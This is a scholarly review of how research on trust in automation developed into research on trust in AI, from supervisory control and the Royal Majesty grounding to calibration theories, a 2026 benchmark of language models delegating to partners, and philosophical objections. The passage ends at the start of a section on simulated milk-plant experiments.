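# From trust in automation to trust in AI: how the concepts and measures changed

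## Where the question of trusting machines came from

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people and technical systems work together. Researchers ask when people rely on a machine that acts or decides for them, when they refuse to, and whether either choice fits what the machine can do. Engineers and psychologists took up these questions in the 1970s and 1980s, with power stations, chemical plants and aircraft in mind. The same questions now apply to anyone who takes advice from an AI system or delegates work to one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

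### The supervisor and the controller

Before computers ran industrial processes, operators held a temperature or a course steady by hand. Once computers took over, operators mostly watched them. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, called this supervisory control. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer. The computer closes the control loop itself, reading the sensors and acting on the process without a new order for each action. Their simplest example was an elevator whose doors close automatically, but whose operator can push a button to reverse them when a passenger is about to step in. In a larger plant, the supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Sheridan, Fischhoff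 and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in nuclear plants, ships, urban transit, deep-sea robotics and the monitoring of hospital patients.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a person who supervises staff. The supervisor gives general directives, which the staff turn into detailed actions, and receives summaries in return. A supervisor of machines has the same difficulty as a supervisor of people. Both see the process only through what their subordinates report, and nobody can follow every event in a complex plant at once.

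Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, showed how badly this arrangement suits the person in it. Designers who think the operator unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. One of the leftover tasks is monitoring. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Another is taking over when something goes wrong. That calls for manual skill, which decays without use, and for a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. (Operators of manual plants, Bainbridge noted, might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of the process.)

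The irony most relevant to trust is that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it makes fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and on more variables. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge used the word "trust" once, in passing, when she warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. But she had described the situation the word later came to be used for, in which operators need trust because they cannot verify everything the computer does.

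### Why engineers called it trust

According to Lee and See, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, had already argued in 1975 that trust may mediate the relationship between people and automation just as it does between one person and another. In February 1983 he chaired a two-day workshop of nine specialists in Sarasota, Florida, and trust has its own heading in the resulting report.

In that passage, which runs to about two pages, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that supervisors who do not trust the lower-level system may spend much of their time checking it, and past some point will prefer to do the job themselves. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the operator perceives the system to be, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. The operator judges both the system's performance, such as whether an emergency subsystem will work, and its reports on its own performance, such as whether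 to believe a warning light. Sheridan and Hennessy proposed measuring an operator's trust to predict what the operator would do. They also expected that trust to become more appropriate over time if the system gave reasonable feedback.

They expected novices to start out wary of a new or poorly understood system and thought this usually appropriate, partly because novices are unreliable themselves. But they also cited a conflicting 1982 finding by Wood that fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

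The idea that reliance should be appropriate already appears in these two pages from 1984. As a history of ideas, at least, this contradicts a familiar account of the field, in which researchers in the automation era cared about reliability and those in the AI era discovered that reliance should be appropriate. The pages don't show how far experimenters acted on the idea.

### A ship that ran aground

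Lee and See open their review with cases of automation going wrong, including that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995 it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. US accident investigators reported in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

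The ship had left Bermuda for Boston around noon the day before. About half an hour out, the navigator found that the position from the satellite receiver (GPS) agreed to within about a mile with the one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had separated far enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The receiver's data carried a flag for an invalid position, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect it. From then on, the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted west-southwest of its track. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, but it lasted about 33 hours according to the investigators' times.

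As a check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would sound an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, so the check compared two dead-reckoned positions.

The officers had other evidence. In the evening the chief officer assumed a radar target was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It appeared about when and where he expected the buoy, but he could not confirm it by eye because of glare on the water. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. He testified that it was not his practice to check the GPS against Loran-C.

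The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. It then listed the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course. Overreliance is a judgement about behaviour. The crew's testimony reasonably suggests that they also trusted the receiver, but no one measured their trust.

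### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting a system for a given task. The ship's receiver could locate the ship to within 100 metres when it was fully working, but not without its antenna. Perceived trustworthiness is what a person believes those properties to be. The officers evidently believed that the receiver was still using satellite signals.

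Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An officer could believe the GPS receiver is accurate but still not fully trust it, feeling uneasy about leaving the ship to it near a shoal at night. Reliance is behaviour, such as plotting each hourly position from the GPS alone or leaving the autopilot engaged.

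Lee and See use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow. Operators' workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use automation, and operators who have no time to switch it on will not use it, however much they trust it.

Not everyone makes these distinctions. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defined trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation, shown by stated intention or actual use. This definition makes reliance part of trust. But he insisted on separating the automation's measurable trustworthiness from the user's trust. He said writers often confuse the two, and pointed out that some papers use "trustworthiness" for a purely subjective judgement.

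### The paper mills

Lee and See's opposite case comes from Shoshana Zuboff, whose 1988 book on computerized workplaces covered three paper mills. In their summary, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Reviews of the book describe a wider range of reactions. Operators who had judged pulp by hand now had to read it off a screen, and *I wouldn’t bank on IT* recounts their "crisis of trust" over what the symbols meant and what pressing a button really did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* adds that some workers came to rely on the machine completely, while others depended on it without trusting it, which shows that reliance and trust are different.

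*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) described a bank's data analyst who had little or no trust in the system that supplied her figures. She used it because she had to, but she kept parallel records and often redid the calculations by hand, which almost doubled the time a report took.

Refusing to use a machine does not prove distrust of it. Six months after one bank installed a new system, none of twenty credit analysts had used it. They felt that it intruded on the part of their job that required intelligence. Bainbridge knew of a plant whose operators switched the process to manual control at night unless management was present, and she linked this to skill and status. Someone who saw only the usage logs could conclude that both groups distrusted the machines.

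### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of calibration

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two failures their usual names. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should, as some of the mill operators did. Appropriate reliance means using the system when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Lee and See built their review around misuse and disuse, matching the first with overtrust and the second with distrust. They wrote that overtrust "may" lead to misuse, and the bank analysts are a good reason for that caution. They also acknowledged that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since people often rely on automation to varying degrees.

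In this literature, "calibration" has two meanings. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability, and confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the nine at Sarasota, was familiar with both ideas early on. He had co-written a 1982 review of the calibration of probabilities, which dealt with people's judgements. It is hard to establish whether the trust researchers took the word "calibration" from that review.

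A user's trust can be well calibrated on average but still fail to reflect differences between cases. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 55% on hard ones, with as many of each, and a user expects it to be right 75% of the time on every case. That expectation matches the average but is too low for the easy cases and too high for the hard ones. It lacks resolution, which is how far a judgement differs between cases that differ in fact. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were right to trust their receiver when they left harbour, but their trust did not change when the receiver's reliability did, a weakness that Lee and See call low temporal specificity.

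Researchers need two kinds of measures to study this. A system-side measure needs no user; an engineer could have found the receiver's 17-mile error with nobody on the bridge. A human-side measure is about the user, and it may be a questionnaire, a record of behaviour or a bodily signal. For the ship, it might have been a trust rating from each officer, or a count of the positions they plotted without consulting Loran-C. Trust calibration is a relation between the two sides, so a study needs both kinds of measures to establish it.

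### Who came first

Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper, *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, often gets credit for starting the subject. Lee and See cite two earlier works.

The older is Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry's *Cognitive Reliability in Manned Systems* (1973), from the US Army Research Institute. Lee and See list it among laboratory studies showing that trust is a meaningful concept for automation, but they misspell two of the names, which makes it harder to find. Its abstract starts with the reliability of the human component. It says that people compensate for faulty hardware by drawing on other information and past experience, but that their own errors often make the whole system less reliable. Compensating for a machine's errors does involve doubting its output, so the work is relevant, but it looks like a weak candidate for the start of research on trust.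 If observing reliance is enough, Sinaiko's work from 1972 is an older candidate. Bainbridge quotes it on operators who let a computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

Sheridan's 1975 argument is the stronger precedent because it concerns trust itself. By 1984, he and his colleagues had also distinguished actual from perceived trustworthiness, raised the question of whether trust is appropriate, and called for a theory of trust.

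Muir added a paper devoted to trust between people and machines, with a model adapted from accounts of trust between people. It is one of the two sources that Lee and See cite for the idea of trust calibration. Experiments followed, starting with her 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on operators' trust in automatic controllers and their use of them. Neville Moray, later her co-author, was at Toronto in 1983 and had taken part in the Sarasota workshop, so she may well have known of its call for a theory. Her paper can reasonably be called the first sustained theory of the subject, though others had raised the question at least twelve years before.

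### An outline, 1975 to 2026

- 1975: Sheridan extends the idea of trust from people to automation.
- 1980: In *Technology Review*, he describes how computer control alienates the people who work with it.
- 1983–1984: Bainbridge publishes her ironies, and the Sarasota workshop meets and reports.
- 1987: Muir publishes her model.
- 1989–1996: Muir, Moray and John Lee measure trust and reliance in simulated plants, one of them a pasteurization plant.
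- 1997: Parasuraman and Riley publish on misuse and disuse, and the NTSB reports on the *Royal Majesty*.
- 2004: Lee and See bring the scattered findings into one framework.
- 2019: Sheridan still finds no agreed definition of trust, and predicts that trust in more intelligent automation will come to resemble trust in a person.
- 2022–2026: Chat assistants, and then AI agents that carry out whole tasks, put the supervisor's decision before people with no training as operators.

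## Theories of trust, from Muir's model to models for AI

The Sarasota specialists called for a theory of trust in 1984. Bonnie Muir proposed one in 1987 and restated it in 1994. Her theory combined two accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described in 1983 what people expect of those they trust. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had described in 1985 how trust between close partners changes as they get to know each other.

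### Muir's grid

Barber's most general expectation, persistence, is that natural laws, life, and people's moral behavior will continue. Technical competence is the expectation that someone will do their job well, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone will put other people's interests before their own when duty requires it.

Rempel and colleagues described how the basis for such expectations changes over the course of a relationship. Early on, people rely on predictability, reasoning that a partner who has behaved in a certain way before will probably do so again. Later they look beyond individual acts and judge whether the partner is a dependable person. Finally, they develop faith, which lets them trust the partner in situations for which past behaviour offers no evidence.

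Muir crossed the two accounts, with the expectations as rows and the stages as columns. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reproduces the 1994 version. In slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

| | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Events follow natural laws; people and computers behave decently | Nature is lawful; people and computers are decent by nature | Natural laws will hold; people and computers will stay decent |
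| Technical competence | It behaves predictably | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | It consistently behaves responsibly | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

Suppose an operator in a milk plant has watched an automatic controller hold a pump's flow steady all week. If she expects the same today, her trust in its technical competence is based on predictability. If she concludes that it is a sound controller overall, her trust is based on dependability. If she leaves it running during a kind of disturbance that is new to both her and the controller, she has faith in its competence.

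The bottom row is harder to apply, because a pump controller has no interests of its own to set aside. According to Jieun Lee, Muir took responsibility to mean that human motives are reliable, and for a machine these are presumably its designers' motives. An operator who sees that the controller always diverts underheated milk might infer that its designers cared about safety. The top row matters little for a pump, since few operators wonder whether the laws of nature will hold.

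Muir expected trust in a new machine to move through the columns from left to right, as it does between partners. (Her own later experiment with Neville Moray found the reverse order, with faith first.)

### Performance, process and purpose

In 1992 John Lee and Moray gave different names to the grounds on which people trust automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

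An officer on the *Royal Majesty* could have trusted the satellite receiver on any of these grounds. Its position had agreed with the Loran-C position when the ship left Bermuda. He might have known how it worked out a position, or reasoned that the manufacturer built it for navigating ships like his. Knowledge of the process would have helped him most, because he would have known that the receiver keeps producing positions after it loses the satellites.

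Lee and See explained why faith can come first by treating performance, process and purpose as kinds of information rather than successive stages. A new operator may have read what a controller is for but never seen it run, so she can base her trust only on its purpose. They also expected trust based on several of these kinds of information to be sturdier than trust based on one.

In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who studied trust in organizations, summarized the qualities of a trustworthy person as ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence means having intentions that agree with that person's. Lee and See lined up the various lists as follows:

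| Lee and Moray | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues | Barber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Predictability | Technical competence |
| Process | Integrity | Dependability | Persistence |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Faith | Fiduciary responsibility |

Jieun Lee traces Lee and Moray's three bases of trust to Muir's framework. This is more plausible than the account in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022), which says that Lee and Moray adapted the model of Mayer and colleagues. Lee and Moray published three years before that model appeared.

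The match is also loose in several places. Performance fits ability well, but purpose fits benevolence badly, because someone can use a machine, such as a slot machine, exactly as its designers intended and still end up worse off. Process and integrity differ too, since an algorithm can suit a task without anyone regarding it as principled. Lee and See also classify predictability inconsistently, placing it under performance in their text but under process when they sorted the findings of a 1967 study by Jennings.

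In Muir's grid, Barber's expectations and Rempel's stages are independent, so every combination has a cell. Lee and See lose more by putting both lists into the same three rows, which in effect keeps only three of the grid's nine cells. One of the lost cells is faith in a machine's technical competence, where the operator leaves the controller to handle an unfamiliar disturbance. This faith no longer has its own category because it is partly about performance and partly about purpose.

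### Attitude, feedback and fit

By 2004 researchers defined trust in several ways. Lee and See found that some defined it as an expectation, others as a willingness to act, and still others as the state of being at risk. The most widely used definition, from Mayer and colleagues, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Lee and See instead defined trust as an attitude that comes between belief and intention, because if trust is already an intention or an action, researchers cannot separate its effect from those of workload or self-confidence.

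Their model is a loop in which trust affects whether operators use the automation, and using it gives them the information on which their later trust depends. Two operators who begin with nearly equal trust can therefore end up with very different levels of trust if one switches the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other stays on manual control and learns nothing that would change his mind. This problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because people can see how well it works only by letting it run. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen is easier to assess because people can see its suggestions without following them.

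Trust also takes time to respond. Lee and See reported that a first-order differential equation can describe how it changes. In the simplest equation of this type, T is trust, C is the level of trust that the automation's current behaviour would justify, and τ is a time constant:

$$\tau\frac{dT}{dt}=C-T$$

Suppose trust matches capability, C, until a fault lowers C by an amount D. After a time t, trust has fallen by $D(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. If τ is ten minutes, trust has made 63% of the adjustment after ten minutes and 95% after half an hour. Until the adjustment is complete, the operator trusts the machine too much. Trust adjusts this way only if the operator can see that the machine's behaviour has changed, which is why Lee and See gave the display a prominent place in the loop. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* saw no sign of a change, so their trust did not adjust.

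Even a good display does not guarantee that people weigh the evidence. Lee and See distinguished analytic reasoning about the machine from analogical judgements, which rely on categories, rules and reputation, and from emotional responses. They thought emotional responses had the strongest influence. In one of their examples, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted this effect.

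Trust can fail to match the automation's capability in its overall level (calibration), in how much it varies with capability (resolution, a term already used in probability forecasting), or in how closely it follows changes over time (temporal specificity). Lee and See also described functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts individual parts and modes separately. An operator with high functional specificity can keep trusting the heater controller after the pump controller fails.

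In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) credit Lee and See with coining "trust calibration", though the idea goes back at least to Muir. Lee and See's 2004 review, the best known in the field, has "appropriate reliance" in its subtitle.

### Layers of trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers, based on their review of 127 studies from 101 papers covering 2002 to 2013. In Jieun Lee's summary, dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on outside circumstances, such as workload and risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it exists before the first use, based on reputation or similar systems, and some develops during use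 as the person sees how the system performs.

A driver who rents a car that can keep itself in lane may be wary of machines in general (dispositional trust), tired and in heavy rain (situational trust), and reassured by good reviews (initial learned trust). If the car drifts towards the verge twice in the first hour, her dynamic learned trust will fall, though her temperament and the reviews have not changed.

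This helps in interpreting trust ratings. If the driver gives the car 6 out of 7, part of that rating may come from her temperament or an easy road rather than from how well the car steers. Lee and See had already included individual and organizational context, but Hoff and Bashir separated what people bring with them from what they learn.

The boundaries between the layers are not firm. Jieun Lee objects that performance factors in the learned layer also depend on factors that shape initial trust, giving the example of dependability, which Muir tied to dispositions. The objection may be right, but the example seems to confuse the machine's disposition, which Muir meant, with the user's, which Hoff and Bashir meant.

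### Contracts, and a causal test

Researchers in explainable AI, who develop methods for showing how a model reached its output, often gave trust as their goal without defining it. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg tried to supply a definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argued that trust requires vulnerability, meaning that a bad outcome must be possible. By this standard, many experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for interpretable language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and high enough stakes to be suitable for studying trust.

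The next step was to specify what the user trusts the model to do, which they called the contract. It might be "classify this scan correctly", or it might come from the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as protecting privacy. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A user trusts the model to keep the contract when the user perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Including acceptance of vulnerability makes this definition closer to Mayer's than to Lee and See's.

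A contract can cover something narrower than average accuracy. Suppose a model that scores loan applications is right half the time. An explanation reveals that it is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. The model has not improved, but a loan officer can now tell when to believe it. Jacovi and Miller use a similar example (the figures here are illustrative) to argue that trust in a model's correctness is about knowing which cases it gets right, what Lee and See would have called resolution.

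Jacovi and Miller propose a causal test of whether trust is warranted. Trust is warranted only if it is caused by trustworthiness, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. For example, if well-funded companies tend to build both accurate models and attractive interfaces, a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be trusting a good model. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. To test this, a researcher measures trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

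Passing this causal test is different from having calibrated trust, although Jacovi and Miller note that some people call warranted trust "calibrated", and Scharowski and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose a user always expects a model to be 20 percentage points more accurate than it is. When accuracy drops from 70% to 50%, her expectation drops from 90% to 70%. Her trust passes the test because it fell as much as the accuracy did, but it was too high both times. Another user expects 70% throughout because he likes the interface. His expectation was correct at first, but his trust was unwarranted even then. The test detects whether trust responds to the system, which is close to resolution, while calibration also requires the level of trust to be right. A practical problem with the test is that trust may fail to fall because the user hasn't seen enough of the weakened model to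 notice the change.

According to Jacovi and Miller, warranted trust can arise in two ways. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands a model's actual reasoning and it fits her idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust arises from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The two resemble trust based on process and trust based on performance. Jacovi and Miller add that extrinsic trust is really trust in the evaluation. A test set supports it only if the test cases resemble those the user will meet later, and if a good score implies that the model can keep the contract.

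### How users read trustworthiness

Users almost never run such tests. They see a screen and perhaps an accuracy figure or a company logo. Liao and Sundar used the term "trustworthiness cue" for any information in a system that contributes to a judgement of trust. Their MATCH model describes what happens between the AI model and the user's judgement.

Liao and Sundar begin with three attributes of the underlying model, which they call ability, intention benevolence and process integrity. Users learn about these from cues in the system's outputs, in information such as accuracy figures and documentation, and in the design of the interaction. They either examine the cues carefully or apply a rule of thumb. One rule is that machines are more reliable than people. Another is that a system that can explain itself must be capable. Liao and Sundar think this second rule may account for findings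 that explanations lead people to trust AI too much. People who lack time, knowledge or motivation are more likely to use such rules, so a cue that helps an expert can mislead a novice.

Rules of thumb are not always bad, though. Liao and Sundar discuss people's tendency to think well of an AI that agrees with them. If the hypothetical symptom-checking app they use to illustrate MATCH agrees with a doctor's own diagnosis, the doctor has some evidence that it works, while a patient who had guessed the same illness has much less.

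Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects something relevant about the model, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. To discourage deception, they recommend expensive cues, such as certification or a record of audits. The idea comes from evolutionary theories of signalling, in which a signal is reliable if animals that lack the quality it indicates cannot produce it. It's less clear that this works for software, because an attractive interface is expensive too, and Jacovi and Miller used it as their example of a cue that has no causal connection with a good model. Expensive cues help only when they are easier to produce for a good system than for a bad one, as when an independent auditor fails bad systems. Another drawback, which Liao and Sundar acknowledge, is that expensive cues put small companies at a disadvantage.

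Nadine Schlicker and Markus Langer published a related account in 2021, which Schlicker and colleagues developed into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) summarizes the earlier version as saying that nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so users infer it from cues. Their assessment is accurate to the degree that perceived and actual trustworthiness agree. *Trust in AI* (2024) lists four conditions for an accurate assessment. The cue must be relevant and available to the user, who must detect it and interpret it correctly.

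On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, the Loran-C position was relevant and available, but the second officer did not detect that it disagreed with the GPS. The chief officer detected the radar target where he expected a buoy, but he interpreted it wrongly. A designer would need different remedies for these failures. An alarm that sounded when the receivers disagreed would have helped the second officer.

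The model draws on David Funder's 1995 work in psychology. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), actual trustworthiness depends on the system's characteristics and the user's standards. An investment program with large swings in value might be trustworthy for someone saving for thirty years but not for someone who retires next spring. This makes it harder to treat trustworthiness as a single score that a laboratory can publish. Perceptions are also a limited guide to trust, since *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes the accuracy of a user's assessment of trustworthiness as only one facet of trust calibration.

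### What learning, opacity and conversation added

Much of this was already in Lee and See, including the display, the shortcuts in judgement and the danger of relying on one kind of evidence, but learning systems required some additions. Liao and Sundar count improvability as part of a model's ability, along with equal performance across groups of people and robustness when the data change. An operator can use a pump controller's record to predict much of its future behaviour, but a learned model's record is less useful if the cases have changed or the developer has retrained the model. This is one reason why trust in the evaluation matters so much to Jacovi and Miller.

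Opacity made the process basis harder to use. A pump operator could in principle learn the control rule, whereas users of a large model mostly depend on an explanation generated by another program, which they must also trust. Conversation adds another difficulty, because the wording of an answer is both the output that users must judge and a cue to its quality, and a model can easily produce a confident tone. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, proposes applying Schlicker's approach to perceptions of privacy and of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as well as to trust.

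Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) propose a more thorough revision in *Ties of Trust*. They argue that Lee and See's definition oversimplifies trust in systems that change, and that most models run in one direction, from the machine's qualities to the user. Their "bowtie" model has the user's background on one side, the technology and the people behind it on the other, and trust as the knot. The criticism is partly unfair to Lee and See, who included a feedback loop and the user's context, but it is stronger where it draws attention to the people behind the system. The supporting study had 29 participants in Greece, about three-quarters of them university students, who used a tool that analysed political speeches with ChatGPT. Human involvement in checking the analysis increased trust, and a lack of transparency reduced it. With so few participants, the study illustrates the model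 but is only a weak test of it.

Another proposed addition is distrust. Scharowski and colleagues argue for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes that a person can hold at once, rather than treating distrust as low trust. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that both help people cope with uncertainty. People who trust stop considering certain bad outcomes and take the risk, while people who distrust dwell on those outcomes and take precautions. Jacovi and Miller likewise treat distrust as more than the absence of trust. They define it as a belief that the model cannot keep a contract, which is what a designer should want people to believe about a bad model.

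### The AI as the one who trusts

AI agents now hand work to people and to one another, so a model must also decide when to accept someone else's contribution. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven language models on 324 scenarios in which the model works with an imperfect partner. At each of three stages the model can, for example, delegate, pay to check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The scenarios specify all the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action. The expected cost of an action a, after a history h of earlier actions and feedback, is

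$$Q_t^*(h,a)=\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid h,a]+\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\,V_{t+1}^*(h,a,o)$$

Here $c_t$ is the immediate cost, $o$ is the feedback the action might reveal, and $V_{t+1}^*$ is the lowest expected cost from then on. The best action has the smallest $Q$. Checking a partner's work is therefore worthwhile only if the result could improve a later decision by more than the check costs.

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, while the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 183. The models often checked their partner unnecessarily. In 32 scenarios it was best not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046.

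Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories to test whether they changed their behaviour when the evidence warranted it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but chose the best action both times in only 86.1% of pairs. For instance, it bought protection it did not need after a partner succeeded, and bought even more after a failure. The same gap separates Jacovi and Miller's causal test from trust calibration, because trust can change in the right direction while starting from the wrong level.

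Chu and Huang measured reliance. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and a language model's choices alone do not establish that it has one. Chu and Huang's benchmark has an advantage over most studies of people, because they wrote the rules and so know the correct amount of reliance exactly, whereas the probabilities are not given for real collaborators.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone may feel betrayed by a friend who breaks a promise but only annoyed with a clock that stops. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), the philosopher Mark Ryan argued that people can rely on AI, as they do on a clock, but cannot trust it. Some accounts of trust require a belief that the other party has goodwill, and others require a belief that they are responsible for what they do. AI satisfies neither, because it has no emotions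 and nobody can hold it responsible. It does satisfy accounts that treat trust as a rational expectation about behaviour, but Ryan thought these describe reliance, not trust. He also worried that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

Lee and See conceded that automation has no intentions and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, but argued that a machine embodies its designers' intentions and that people attribute intentions to machines anyway, especially to machines that speak. They also described a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which people ran a simulated milk plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another person. Those who believed this based their decisions to hand over control partly on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others,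 which played no part for those who knew they were dealing with a machine. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when performance declined.

Jacovi and Miller defined AI as automation to which the user attributes intent, and accepted that trust in other automation might simply be reliance. On this view, one driver could trust a navigation program while another only relies on it. Their use of the word "contract" also goes some way towards meeting Ryan's worry about responsibility, because they chose it partly to imply that the developer has an obligation.

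These replies show that people have something like trust in machines, but not that the machines deserve it in Ryan's sense. Ryan could accept every experimental result and still hold that users are mistaken. Ryan also takes "reliance" to include a confident expectation, whereas human factors researchers use the word only for behaviour. Zuboff's bank analyst relied on her system in the behavioural sense, since she used it every day but expected it to be wrong. Researchers need some word for what she lacked, and if philosophers reserve "trust" for people, "confidence" would probably do. Ryan's objection is stronger against the official term "trustworthy AI", which can suggest that a product has good intentions.

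### The objection to trust as a target

In October 2026, Benk and Sokol published a different objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept that people can trust AI and that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but deny that calibration should be the general goal when people make decisions with AI.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI was well placed regarding the path's length, but it is hard to see how that shows whether she decided well. She could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

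Benk and Sokol describe a hierarchy of decisions. The lowest level is the choice of a path. Above it is the choice of a strategy, such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to an adviser. Above that are decisions about what the goals and alternatives are. Trusting an AI is a form of delegation, so trust calibration helps with only one of many strategies. In studies where people can only accept or reject a recommendation, the researchers have already made all the other decisions.

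They add that calibrating trust requires a fixed standard of correctness. There may be no such standard in what they call large-world problems, where people do not know all the possible outcomes or even all their own goals. A conversation with an AI can also change what the user wants, and so change the standard for judging the AI's advice.

Jacovi and Miller's contracts answer part of this. The hiking program was trustworthy with respect to the contract "find the shorter path", but that contract didn't cover getting anyone down safely. A hiker who knew this would have trusted the program to find the shorter path and looked elsewhere for advice about the storm. But contracts don't help someone who hasn't yet worked out what she wants from the adviser, and these cases concern Benk and Sokol most.

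Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that trust calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) defined appropriate reliance with statistical decision theory, much as Chu and Huang do for language models. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only because someone has already specified the outcomes and their values. That seems right, but many practical tasks can be specified this way, at least in part. Whether a scan shows a fracture, for example, has an answer even if the choice of treatment is open. Benk and Sokol report no experiment to support their argument. They would judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, but they do not say how to measure either. They also admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends badly, for example in a head injury.

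## Experiments with operators in simulated plants

From 1989, Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee tested ideas about trust on people running a computer-simulated milk plant. Because the researchers programmed the plant's faults, they knew how well each automatic controller worked and could compare this with how much the operators said they trusted it and how often they used it.

### The milk plant

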